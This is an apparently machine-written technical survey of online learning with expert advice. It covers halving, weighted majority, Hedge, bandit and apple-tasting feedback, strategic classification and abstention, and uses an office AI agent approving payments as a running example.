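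Randomization never cuts the number of mistakes by more than half, and for some pools it barely reduces it. In the pool of 1,024 suspected accounts, the adversary can ask about one account after another until a coin flip makes one unsafe. This takes just under two questions on average, so the agent should expect just under one mistake, compared with at most one for a deterministic agent. With 1,024 spending limits, randomization reduces the number from ten to an expected five.

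When the lowest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is large, the adversary can force most of them in little more than twice as many rounds, so the learner can't count on them being spread over a long period. Filmus and colleagues extend both dimensions to pools whose best expert makes up to k mistakes.

### Naming the expert in advance

The best methods hear the day's advice before choosing whom to follow, but an office might require its agent to name a responsible advisor every morning, before anyone knows what the day's action will be. In *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, Chase and Mehalel (2026) study how this requirement affects the number of mistakes. A learner might face such a restriction because only the rules in the pool are feasible, or because people need to be able to interpret its rule.

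If the agent uses a fixed method to name its advisor, the adversary can make it wrong every day, even in some infinite pools of Littlestone dimension 1. Chase and Mehalel prove that if the agent uses randomness to name it, the expected number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to L log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of days. The best earlier bound had the sixth power of log T. They also show that for some pools the expected number of mistakes must grow in proportion to L log T, so no fixed limit holds for those pools over an unlimited number of days.

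The example of the suspected accounts shows where the logarithm comes from. Every advisor suspects some account, so the agent can't trust them all. One strategy is to follow an advisor picked at random each day from all n. The adversary then keeps proposing safe payments to accounts that someone suspects, and the agent wrongly blocks each with probability 1/n, which adds up to T/n mistakes on average over T days. The other strategy is to pick only from advisors who haven't yet been wrong. The adversary then works through the accounts one by one, which causes about ln n mistakes on average. If n is around T/log T, both strategies lead to roughly log T mistakes. An agent that can follow the majority makes at most one.

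### Learning from chains of reasoning

Researchers are now applying the same tools to systems that reach an answer in many steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, revised in November 2026, treats a language model as an unknown rule that adds one symbol at a time to a text. The learner sees the starting text and must predict the last symbol after a given number of steps. Each candidate rule is an expert, and one of them is perfect.

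If the learner sees the whole chain of steps after each round, it can limit its mistakes to at most the Littlestone dimension of the rules for a single step, however long the chain is. The proof adapts Littlestone's. The learner groups the surviving rules by the chain they would produce from the starting text, and predicts the chain whose group has the highest dimension. At most one group can have the same dimension as all the surviving rules together, so every mistake lowers the dimension of the rules that remain.

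If the learner sees only the final answer, the bound can grow with the length of the chain, though at most logarithmically, because small disagreements add up over many steps. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, 99.9% of the remaining rules agree. A learner that saw every step could eliminate nearly all of them whenever the majority was wrong. But only about 37% of the rules agree on the entire chain, so the rules can split much more evenly on the final answer, and each mistake then eliminates far fewer of them.

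These bounds assume that a rule always continues the same text in the same way. Language models often choose their next symbol at random, and the paper shows that this can make learning from final answers much harder. Even with two candidate rules, the expected regret can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

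## When the best expert sometimes errs: weighted majority and multiplicative weights

If even the best expert sometimes errs, halving can permanently discard it after its first mistake. Other methods let such an expert keep or regain its influence, and they bound the agent's mistakes in terms of k, the number of mistakes the best expert makes.

### One slip

Suppose advisor C will be wrong only once in 1,000 days, on the first day. A harmless payment comes up, and C and six other advisors call it unsafe. Only H, who calls everything safe, is right. The halving algorithm crosses off the seven who were wrong and copies H from then on. For the next 200 days only safe actions come up, so H's record stays perfect. Then someone proposes deleting the customer database. All seven discarded advisors object, but the agent follows H, who calls the deletion safe.

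The list is empty that evening, which proves that the pool never contained a perfect expert. But having an expert left on the list doesn't prove that a perfect one exists. H had survived for 201 days only because nobody had asked the kind of question it gets wrong. An agent that concluded it would make no more mistakes because only H remained would have been most confident just before H was deleted.

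Halving makes at most one more mistake than its usual bound before its list of advisors is empty. With eight advisors, the list can shrink from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0, which takes four mistakes.

### Starting again with everyone

The simplest repair is to put all the experts back on the list whenever it is empty. Each time the list empties, every expert has made at least one mistake since the last restart, including the best one. So the list can empty at most k times. Each of these stretches costs the learner at most ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 mistakes, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the last stretch, in which someone survives, costs at most ⌊log₂ N⌋. In total,

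M ≤ k(⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1) + ⌊log₂ N⌋.

With 1,024 experts, this gives 21 mistakes if the best expert errs once and 65 if it errs five times. Blum gives the slightly lower figure of (k + 1) log₂ N, which leaves out the extra mistake that empties the list. The adversary can force that mistake. With k = 1, it has 512 experts err at the learner's first mistake, 256 others at the second, and so on, until each expert has erred once and the learner has made 11 mistakes. It then forces ten more on the refilled list, for a total of 21, and the last remaining expert has still erred only once.

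Blum objects that this method "seems wasteful" because the learner forgets everything at each restart. After a restart, the vote of an advisor who has been wrong 300 times counts as much as that of one who has been wrong once.

### Weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth keeps a weight for each expert.

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. The learner adds up the weights on each side and gives the answer with the greater total.
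3. If that answer is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert who gave it by β, a fixed number that is at least 0 and less than 1.

In the eight-advisor example with β = 1/2, seven advisors and the agent are wrong on the first day. The weight of each of those seven falls to 1/2, while H keeps a weight of 1. If all eight advisors correctly approve the next 200 actions, the weights stay the same. When the database deletion comes up, the other seven advisors object with a total weight of 3.5 against H's 1, so the agent refuses.

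The proof of the mistake bound follows the total weight, as the halving proof followed the number of survivors. Let W be the total just before a mistake. The experts who were wrong hold at least half of W, because the learner sided with them, and they keep only a fraction β of what they had. The new total is therefore at most W/2 + βW/2, or W(1 + β)/2. After M mistakes it is at most N((1 + β)/2)ᴹ. The best expert has lost weight at most k times, so it alone still has at least βᵏ. Hence

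βᵏ ≤ N((1 + β)/2)ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

For β = 1/2, the bound is 2.41(k + log₂ N). For β = 0, an expert's first mistake reduces its weight to zero, so the method is the halving algorithm. The formula then gives the halving algorithm's bound of log₂ N when k = 0, but no finite bound when k is 1 or more.

With 1,024 experts and β = 1/2, the learner makes at most 36 mistakes if the best expert makes five, compared with at most 65 with restarts. If one expert is perfect, the bound is 24 mistakes, compared with ten for halving, because the learner keeps unreliable experts in the vote. Restarts have the better bound when the best expert makes at most one mistake.

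### Choosing how much to punish a mistake

A small β discounts experts quickly, and a β close to 1 discounts them slowly. If the best of 1,024 experts makes five mistakes, lowering β from 1/2 to 0.2 reduces the bound from 36 to 29. If the best expert makes 1,000 mistakes, slower discounting is better, and raising β from 1/2 to 0.85 reduces the bound from 2,433 to 2,173.

As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying k, the best expert's number of mistakes, approaches 2, but the factor multiplying ln N grows without limit. If the learner has a rough estimate of k, it can choose β to balance the two and make at most 2k + 2√(k ln N) + log₂ N mistakes.

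None of this helps much if the best expert is mediocre. Blum calls the bound for β = 1/2 "not so good" when the best expert is wrong 20% of the time. Over 1,000 days, with 1,024 experts, the best expert would make 200 mistakes and the bound would allow the agent up to 505, about as many as it would make on average by tossing a coin.

### Several good experts, false reports and changing experts

The bound improves if the pool contains several good experts. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if r experts each make at most k mistakes, N/r replaces N in the formula. If 64 of the 1,024 experts make at most five mistakes each and β = 1/2, the bound falls from 36 to 21. The learner doesn't need to know which experts these are or how many there are.

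The method also tolerates false reports about outcomes. If one advisor is perfect but the evening report is wrong once, the advisor appears to have made one mistake, so k is 1. The agent then disagrees with the reports at most 26 times. It might also have made a mistake on the misreported day that went uncounted because its prediction matched the false report, so it makes at most 27 real mistakes.

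The problem is harder when the best expert changes over time. Suppose the compliance officer is right about everything until the regulations change in July, and from then on only a newly retrained AI model is right. If the model was wrong at 20 of the agent's earlier mistakes, its weight is below one millionth. The other experts' weights would have to shrink by about as much before the model's vote had much effect.

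Littlestone and Warmuth deal with this by having the learner stop reducing a weight once it is below a small share of the average weight, say a tenth. With β = 1/2 and 1,024 experts, their bound then allows at most 44 mistakes in any period, plus about three for each mistake made by that period's best expert. The learner doesn't have to know when one period ends and the next begins. But each change of best expert can add another 44 mistakes, so the bound is useful only if changes are rare.

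### Counting the ways an expert could slip

Multiplying by the same β every time is convenient, but other weights give a better guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) find them in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* by applying the halving algorithm to a larger pool of experts.

If the learner knows that the best expert makes at most one mistake, it can replace each expert with a set of variants. One variant copies the expert every day, another gives the opposite answer on the first day only, another on the second day only, and so on. One variant of the best expert is then perfect, so halving works again.

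A pool with a variant for every day would grow with the length of the series. But halving needs to update its list only after its own mistakes, so a variant only has to specify at which of the learner's mistakes its expert is wrong. If the learner makes q mistakes, there are C(q, i) ways for an expert to be wrong at exactly i of them, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. The learner has halved the enlarged pool q times and at least one variant is left, so

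2^q ≤ N × [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)].

The mistake bound is the largest q that satisfies this inequality. For 1,024 experts and one slip, the right-hand side is 1,024(q + 1). The inequality holds at q = 13, since 8,192 is less than 14,336, but fails at q = 14, since 16,384 is more than 15,360. The learner therefore makes at most 13 mistakes. With five slips, the bound is 26.

The learner can weight each expert by the number of variants it has left, without listing them. These counts are sums of binomial coefficients, so the method is called binomial weights. In the example with one slip, every expert starts with 15 variants, one that never slips and one for a slip at each of 14 possible mistakes (one more than the bound allows). Fourteen of them vote with their expert. The last votes against it, because in that variant the expert is wrong this time. If the learner and the expert both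 err, only this last variant survives, and the expert's weight falls from 15 to 1. After ten mistakes by the learner, an expert with a clean record has five variants left, so a slip at the eleventh cuts its weight from 5 to 1. The penalty becomes milder as the learner makes more mistakes, whereas weighted majority uses the same β throughout.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this bound is never worse than the weighted majority bound, for any β. Part of the gap comes from a loose analysis of weighted majority. With three experts, binomial weights make at most 2k + 1 mistakes, which is optimal, while the best weighted majority formula adds a term that grows with √k. But the weighted majority algorithm also makes at most 2k + 1 mistakes in this case if β is below 1/2.

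Binomial weights need a correct limit on k. If every expert makes more mistakes than the limit, all the variants can disappear and the learner has no answer, just as with halving. Weighted majority with a positive β never has this problem, and its bound holds for every k at once.

### Twenty questions with lies

The same inequality appears in a version of twenty questions that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam introduced. One player thinks of a number from 1 to N, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to k times.

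Each number corresponds to an expert, and each lie to a mistake. A yes to "Is it above 500,000?" counts as a lie against every number up to 500,000, just as an outcome counts as a mistake against every expert who predicted the opposite. A number is eliminated once it has more than k lies against it.

Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one number among a million if every answer is true. If one answer may be a lie, each number needs a separate string of answers for each of the q questions where the lie could fall, plus one for no lie. These 1,000,000 × (q + 1) strings must all be different, and there are only 2^q possible strings, so at least 25 questions are necessary. A learner with a million experts, the best of which errs at most once, makes at most 24 mistakes, because 24 is the largest q for which 1,000,000 × (q + 1) exceeds 2^q.

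The questioner splits the numbers as the adversary splits the experts, but the questioner wants a short game and the adversary a long one. Joel Spencer found a way to split the pool so evenly that the other player can't make the game either shorter or longer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use it to prove that binomial weights come within one mistake of the best possible deterministic method when the pool is large enough. Their proof requires a pool on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which is billions of experts for five slips. For a pool of 1,024 and five slips, another of their lower bounds gives 21 mistakes. The best deterministic guarantee there is between 21 and 26.

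### Why a deterministic learner pays double

All the deterministic bounds so far contain a term of at least 2k, and better weights can't remove it. If two advisors always give opposite, fixed answers, as in the earlier example, the adversary can make the agent wrong 2k + 1 days in a row, while the better advisor is wrong on only k of them.

Littlestone and Warmuth extend this to any pool with at least two different experts. If the pool has Littlestone dimension d, the adversary first follows a mistake tree and forces d − 1 mistakes. At least two experts have still made no mistakes, and they disagree about some question. The adversary asks that question 2k + 1 times and contradicts the learner every time. The learner makes d + 2k mistakes in total, while one of the two experts makes at most k.

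In this argument the same question has different correct answers on different days. That can happen in an office if the outcome depends on something the agent can't see, such as whether a customer's account has been hacked since the last payment.

The factor of two matters a lot when even the best advisor is often wrong. If that advisor errs on a quarter of all days, a deterministic agent can't guarantee being right more than half the time.

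### Following an expert at random

A learner can avoid this factor of two if the adversary can't predict its answers. In randomized weighted majority, the learner picks an expert at random each day, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and copies that expert's answer. Every evening, even if its own answer was correct, the learner multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a factor of β.

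The proof is short. Suppose that on some day the experts who are wrong hold a share F of the total weight. The learner errs with probability F. The update removes a share (1 − β)F of the total, so the natural logarithm of the total falls by at least (1 − β)F. If M now stands for the expected number of mistakes, the sum of these probabilities, then the logarithm falls by at least (1 − β)M over the whole series. It starts at ln N and can't drop below k ln β, because the best expert still has that much weight. Therefore

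M ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

As β approaches 1, the factor in front of k approaches one instead of two.

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend the method beyond right and wrong answers and call it Hedge. In their example, a gambler divides his stake among friends who bet on horses, giving more to those who have done well. Each friend has a loss between 0 and 1 in each race, and the gambler's loss is the weighted average of theirs. The update multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss. In the office, a payment delayed by a day might count as a loss of 0.01 and a wrongful deletion as 1.

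If the learner knows an upper limit on k in advance and sets β accordingly, the expected number of mistakes is at most

k + √(2k ln N) + ln N.

The table compares the guarantees for 1,024 experts.

| Method | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with restarts | 10 | 21 | 65 |
| Weighted majority, β = 1/2 | 24 | 26 | 36 |
| Binomial weights | 10 | 13 | 26 |
| Hedge, tuned to k (expected mistakes) | 6.9 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

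The last row holds only on average over the learner's random picks. Littlestone and Warmuth also limit the chance of doing much worse than that average. If the learner makes a fresh random pick each day, and the questions and outcomes don't depend on its earlier picks, a learner whose expected number of mistakes is at most 1,000 makes more than 1,100 in at most 3.6% of runs. Smaller mistake counts vary much more in proportion to their size.

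### How close Hedge comes to the optimum

When one expert is perfect, tuned Hedge follows a random expert that has not yet erred. Its expected number of mistakes can reach ln N, although a better algorithm can limit this to log₄ N. Brânzei and Peres show that log₄ N remains the main term in the best achievable bound as long as the best expert makes far fewer than log N mistakes. In that range, the guarantee for multiplicative weights is about 39% higher than the best achievable bound.

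Littlestone and Warmuth mention a remedy by Vladimir Vovk, who uses the same weights but converts them into probabilities by a different rule. His rule exactly halves the deterministic weighted majority bound. If the best expert makes five mistakes, the bound with β = 0.2 is 14.7 expected mistakes, compared with 20.3 for Hedge.

Filmus and colleagues settle how the best possible guarantee grows. For N experts, the lowest expected number of mistakes that a randomized learner can guarantee is

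k + Θ(√(k log N) + log N),

where Θ means that the expression in brackets is correct up to constant factors, both as an upper and as a lower limit. So Hedge has the right form, and only its constants can improve. They also show that the optimum is half the binomial weights bound plus an error that grows at most with the bound's square root. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had left open whether a randomized learner could always get within a constant of half. It can't.

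The counterexample is again the pair of advisors with fixed answers. Filmus and colleagues calculate the optimum for two experts exactly as

k + (k + ½) C(2k, k)/4ᵏ.

If the better advisor makes 100 mistakes, this is about 105.7, while a deterministic agent can be made to err 201 times. The excess over k, here 5.7 mistakes, grows roughly with the square root of k, so no constant bounds it for every k.

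### Regret over a fixed number of days

Often the number of rounds T is known in advance, but the best expert's number of mistakes k is not. Since k can't exceed T, the Hedge bound gives a regret of at most √(2T ln N) + ln N. Rakhlin (2008), in *Online Learning*, proves a tighter bound of √((T/2) ln N) for a suitable β. With 1,024 advisors, the agent's expected number of mistakes then exceeds the best advisor's by at most 59 over 1,000 days (5.9% of days) and 589 over 100,000 days (0.6%).

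If T is also unknown, the learner can guess a value and double it whenever it is too small, and can do the same for k. Filmus and colleagues give a method that needs no guess. When the optimum for the true k is large, the method's expected number of mistakes exceeds that optimum by only a small fraction.

An expert can be a fixed action as well as a forecaster. Freund and Schapire treat the three moves in rock, paper, scissors as three experts, each always recommending its own move. If a tie counts as half a loss, Hedge's average loss per round approaches at most one half, even if the opponent knows the algorithm and the learner doesn't know the rules. In the same paper, they use the update to combine many weak prediction rules into an accurate one. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey algorithms from many fields that keep a set of weights and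 multiply them at each step, and note that their proofs are usually very similar. Hedge is also a component of an agent that can ask a mentor for help.

### No last mistake

If the best of the 1,024 advisors makes five mistakes and then never errs again, the office agent's mistakes still have a fixed limit, 26 with binomial weights. But most real advisors keep making mistakes. If the best one errs about once every 100 days, k grows with the number of days, and so does every bound in the table.

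After 10,000 days the best advisor has made 100 mistakes, and tuned Hedge guarantees at most 144 expected mistakes. After a million days, the figures are 10,000 and about 10,380. The guarantee has improved from 44% more mistakes than the best advisor to about 4% more, but the total can still grow without limit. No method can prevent this, because the pool might consist of 1,024 advisors who always agree and so are no more useful than one. Filmus and colleagues note that even with a single expert the best possible guarantee is k.

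An agent that knows which advisor is best and always copies it will still make about 100 mistakes in the next 10,000 days. The agent can't tell from the weights which days those will be, because the weights record only how often each advisor has been wrong and contain no information about the current day's question.

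## When the learner does not see every outcome

The halving proof counts the experts that each mistake removes, so it works only if the learner finds out about its mistakes. The office agent often wouldn't see the full outcome. It might have to pay to see each one, hear only that its answer was wrong, or never discover whether an action it refused was safe. The people it judges might also change what they show it once they know its rule. All of these weaken the log₂ N bound, even with a perfect expert in the pool.

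### Paying for each outcome

Suppose an auditor can check whether any decision was right but charges for each review. The agent answers before deciding whether to order a review. A review can therefore prevent later mistakes but not the current one, which abstaining or asking a mentor beforehand could prevent.

When all the survivors agree, the agent needs no review, because the perfect advisor is among them. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, show that it can skip many other reviews too. Their learner follows the majority of the survivors. If a share a of them disagrees with the majority, it looks at the outcome with probability

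−1/log₂ a.

The learner always looks at the outcome when the surviving experts split evenly. It looks half the time when a quarter of them disagree with the majority, a quarter of the time when a sixteenth do, and a tenth of the time when one in 1,024 does.

The expected number of mistakes is still at most log₂ N. If the majority is right, the agent makes no mistake, and looking can only shorten its list. If the minority is right, the agent makes one mistake. When it looks, only the minority, a share a of the survivors, remains, so the logarithm of their number falls by log₂(1/a). The agent looks with probability 1/log₂(1/a), so the expected fall per mistake is exactly one, even though the agent never notices some of its mistakes. With a lower probability of looking, the expected fall would be less than one and this argument would fail.

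The guarantee now holds only on average. Suppose the perfect advisor is the only one who disagrees, and the same question comes up every day. An agent that ordered every review would make one mistake. This agent keeps giving the wrong answer until it happens to order one, which takes ten days on average and more than 20 days in about 12% of runs.

If no advisor is perfect, even unanimous advisors can be wrong, so the agent has to order some reviews even when they all agree. Castro and colleagues then order a review with a probability of about 4a(1 − a) plus a small constant, where a is now a share of the total weight. With 1,024 advisors and 10,000 days, the constant is about 2.5%. If one advisor is better than all the others by a fixed margin, the number of reviews grows roughly with the square root of T. In the worst case, the agent must order reviews on a fixed share of all days to keep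 regret at order √T.

### Hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Suppose the agent has to send each invoice to one of ten departments. A department that receives the wrong invoice rejects it without saying where it belongs. This is called bandit feedback.

Let K be the number of possible answers. If the agent gave the survivors' most common answer each time and learned the correct department every evening, it would make at most ten mistakes with 1,024 advisors, for any K. Each mistake would at least halve the list, because at most half of the survivors could have given the correct answer.

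A bare "wrong" removes only the advisors who gave the agent's own answer. The others may have named nine different departments, and the agent can't tell which was correct. Since the agent gave the most common answer, it removes at least a share 1/K of the survivors. After M mistakes, at most N(1 − 1/K)ᴹ are left, and since the perfect expert is always among them,

M ≤ K ln N.

For 1,024 advisors and ten departments, this gives 69 mistakes. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) improves the bound to K ln(N/K) + K − 1, or 55 mistakes, because each mistake removes at least one whole advisor once only a few remain. Rounding the number of advisors removed up to a whole number at every mistake gives exactly 49. An adversary can force all 49 by splitting the survivors as evenly as possible among the departments and always answering "wrong".

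If an agent only answers "safe" or "unsafe", it can infer the correct answer from being told it was wrong, so it loses no information by not seeing the outcome. At the other extreme, each of the 1,024 advisors might draft a different reply to a customer, with only one of them right. Each "wrong" then rules out only one advisor, and the agent can make 1,023 mistakes.

Filmus and colleagues show that the best deterministic mistake bound grows in proportion to K(log(N/K) + 1), and the best randomized bound in proportion to K log_K N. For the invoices, their randomized bound is about 30 expected mistakes. Randomizing can help more here than with full outcomes, where it at most halves the number of mistakes. In some structured pools, it reduces the number by a factor of roughly K.

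Several replies to a customer may also be acceptable. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies rules that assign each question a set of correct answers. Their example is a language model whose training data contain one good reply to each prompt. Users may also indicate whether the model's own reply was acceptable. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David don't analyze a learner that is told only "right" or "wrong", because they consider that feedback "very weak".

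The same signal can be valuable, however, when the learner also sees an example of a correct answer. If no rule in the pool is perfect, a learner that sees only the example can have regret proportional to T, even with just three rules. If it also learns whether its own answer was right, its regret grows only slightly faster than √T for any finite pool.

### No outcome after a refusal

If the office agent sees outcomes only for the actions it approves, it faces a problem researchers call apple tasting, named for the fact that you can only find out whether an apple is good by eating it. Chase and Mehalel (2025) give the example of a spam filter in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Users complain about spam in their inbox, but they rarely check the spam folder for legitimate mail.

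A wrong refusal leaves the agent's list unchanged, so the halving algorithm can refuse the same reliable supplier every day and make T mistakes in T days.

The agent could instead approve an action whenever at least one survivor calls it safe. It would then never refuse a safe action. But each unsafe approval might remove only one advisor, so the agent could approve as many as N − 1 unsafe actions.

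Chase and Mehalel give a method between these two. For each survivor, the agent counts the days on which that advisor said "safe" but the agent refused. An advisor with a count of d has weight 2^(ηd), where η is a small positive number. The agent approves an action if the survivors who call it safe have a total weight of at least N. If the action turns out to be unsafe, the agent removes every advisor who called it safe. So a few advisors can get an action approved even if the rest call it unsafe, once the agent has refused their advice often enough.

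We can bound the two kinds of mistakes separately.

- **Wrong refusals.** Each one raises the perfect advisor's count by one. Once the count reaches (log₂ N)/η, that advisor alone has a weight of N, and the agent approves whatever it calls safe. So there are at most about (log₂ N)/η wrong refusals.
- **Wrong approvals.** Each one removes a weight of at least N. The total weight starts at N and grows only when the agent refuses, by less than ηN each time. Over T days, there are therefore at most about ηT wrong approvals.

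Setting η to √((log₂ N)/T) balances the two and makes the total about 2√(T log₂ N). With 1,024 advisors and 1,000 days, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes of each kind, or 200 in total. When the agent saw every outcome, the limit was ten mistakes, however many days there were.

A smaller η makes the agent more cautious. At η = 0.02, it approves at most 20 unsafe actions over the 1,000 days but may refuse up to 500 safe ones. An office that fears deletions more than delays would probably accept this, though the agent still has to try some actions that most of its advisors call unsafe.

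The dependence on T is unavoidable if there are at least as many experts as days. Chase and Mehalel prove this with an adversary that divides the surviving experts into groups. For 1,024 advisors and 1,000 days, it uses ten groups, and each day one group says "safe" while the others say "unsafe". If the agent always refuses, each group will have called 100 actions safe, and the adversary can declare any group right, which makes 100 of the refusals wrong. If the agent approves, the action turns out to be unsafe, but only about a tenth of the survivors drop out, so it would take about 40 such mistakes to leave fewer than ten advisors. Any mixture of refusing and approving still leads to on the order of √(T log N) mistakes.

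Before this work, the known methods for apple tasting were randomized, except those for a few special pools. Randomized methods do slightly better on average.

An agent can make far fewer mistakes on some pools if it chooses the order of the questions. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company that reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview and in what order. In the earlier pool with an advisor for every possible spending limit, an adversary who picks the payments can make the agent wrong every day. But an agent that has all the payments at the start can approve them from smallest to largest. When one turns out to be unsafe, it refuses the rest, so it makes only one mistake.

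Not every pool allows this. Devale and colleagues prove that the best guarantee for n questions takes one of four forms, depending on the pool: a fixed number, a number that grows without limit but no faster than log n, roughly √n, or a fixed share of n. For a randomized learner facing an adversary who picks the order, earlier work found only three possibilities: a fixed number, √n, or a fixed share of n.

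### People who adapt to the rule

So far the learner's rule hasn't affected the cases it sees. But a loan applicant who knows how a bank decides may open extra credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) study this problem in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. Each day the learner announces a rule, and an applicant makes a change within their reach if it will get them approved. The learner sees the applicant only after the change, then learns whether they deserved approval. A perfect expert is now one whose rule would make no mistakes if every applicant responded to it.

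Halving can fail completely here. Suppose an office screens new suppliers, and a reliable supplier can obtain any one of ten certificates. Each of ten advisors accepts a different certificate and nothing else. If the office announced any single advisor's rule, the supplier would get that certificate and the office would correctly approve the supplier. But nine of the ten advisors reject any given certificate, so the majority's rule accepts none. The supplier then has no reason to get one, and the office wrongly rejects the supplier. No advisor's rule would have led to this mistake, so the office removes nobody and repeats the mistake with the next reliable supplier. If it judged the advisors by the supplier it saw, who had no certificate, it would remove all ten.

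Ahmadi and colleagues repair halving by accounting for the changes people can make. Let Δ be the largest number of alternatives open to anyone, here ten. The agent accepts a certificate if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the survivors accept it. If it wrongly approves someone, all the survivors who accept that certificate were wrong and drop out. If it wrongly refuses someone, that person had at most Δ + 1 ways to appear, including no change, and less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the survivors accepted each one. So more than 1/(Δ + 2) of the survivors would have refused the person however they appeared, and these survivors drop out.

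Every mistake therefore removes at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2), so the agent makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. With ten certificates and 1,024 advisors, the bound is 83 mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, even when the pool has only about Δ experts.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a randomized method whose bound doesn't depend on Δ. On most days the agent announces the rule of a randomly chosen surviving advisor, but with probability p it announces that it will approve everyone. The applicant then has no reason to change anything, so the agent sees them as they are and can remove every advisor whose rule would have failed.

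Suppose a share δ of the survivors would be wrong about today's applicant. The agent errs with probability δ on an ordinary day, and it removes that same share of survivors on a day when it approves everyone. A mistake is therefore likely only when approving everyone would shorten the list considerably. With p = √((ln N)/T), the expected number of mistakes is at most about 2√(T ln N). For 1,024 advisors and 1,000 days, this is about 160, of which up to 83 come from approving everyone. This is worse than the deterministic bound of 83 for ten certificates, but much better than the bound of 707 for a hundred.

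The agent must reveal which rule it has drawn before people respond. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the agent keeps the draw secret, people respond to the probabilities instead, and the agent's regret can grow in proportion to T.

Randomizing helps only to a limited extent. Hutton and colleagues construct a pool in which each advisor again accepts one certificate, but an unreliable supplier can now obtain every certificate except one, for example number 7, so only advisor 7 would refuse it. If the agent announces advisor 3's rule, the supplier shows certificate 3, and the agent learns only that advisor 3 was wrong. The adversary uses other applicants to cause mistakes by rules from outside the pool, such as refusing everyone. The number of mistakes any learner makes is then at least proportional to the smaller of √T and N.

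All these methods require the agent to know what people can change. Hutton and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to N in the worst case. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that the agent can achieve this rate by following one surviving advisor at a time.

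## Asking for help instead of guessing

The halving algorithm has to answer every question, so it guesses whenever the surviving experts disagree. An agent with a mentor can ask for the answer instead. We assume for now that the mentor is always right and that one expert in the pool is perfect. The agent can then avoid all mistakes, but it may have to ask the mentor a very large number of times.

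### The unanimity rule

The agent keeps the same list of survivors as in halving but uses it more cautiously.

1. If all the survivors agree, the agent gives their answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks the mentor and crosses off every expert who was wrong.

This agent never makes a mistake, because the perfect expert is always on the list and the agent only gives answers that this expert shares. Each query removes at least one expert, since experts who disagree can't all be right. At least one expert always remains, so the agent asks at most N − 1 times.

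An adversary can force all 1,023 queries when each of the 1,024 advisors suspects a different customer account. The adversary first sends a harmless payment to account 1. Only advisor 1 objects, so the query removes only advisor 1. A harmless payment to account 2 then removes only advisor 2, and so on through account 1,023. No other method that rules out mistakes needs fewer queries on these payments. Whenever the surviving advisors disagree, either outcome would fit at least one of them, so any guess the agent made might be wrong.

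| Rule | Most mistakes with 1,024 experts | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 10 | 0 |
| Answer only when the survivors agree | 0 | 1,023 |

In the pool of suspected accounts, halving makes at most one mistake, so the 1,023 queries prevent a single error.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that N − 1 is the exact answer when every group of two or more experts has some question on which exactly one of them dissents. Spending limits meet this condition, because the adversary can always propose a payment that only the lowest surviving limit forbids. The agent can only ask about payments that somebody has proposed. If it could make up its own, it would find the right limit among 1,024 with ten questions, by repeatedly testing the middle remaining limit. But *Reliable prediction* points out that a learner that chooses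 its own questions may ask people "weird" ones instead of informative ones.

For the checklist of 30 conditions, halving makes at most 30 mistakes, while the unanimity rule may need over a billion queries. The adversary first proposes a payment that fails all 30 conditions, then payments that fail 29 of them, then 28, and so on through every combination. Every payment is unsafe, but each time exactly one surviving rule classifies it as safe.

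### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this kind of caution into a general model of learning, usually abbreviated to KWIK. An adversary picks the questions, and the learner may say "I don't know" to any of them. It must meet three requirements:

- Every answer it does give is within a chosen distance ε of the truth.
- The chance that it ever breaks this rule, over the whole run, is at most δ.
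- The number of times it says "I don't know" has a fixed limit, which should grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The learner sees an outcome only after it says "I don't know". This restriction doesn't affect the unanimity rule, because when all the surviving experts agree, the outcome wouldn't eliminate any of them.

Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is there without a certain peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two people are. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs, so the unanimity rule needs at most 379 queries. An owner who memorized what each group of customers did might need over a million.

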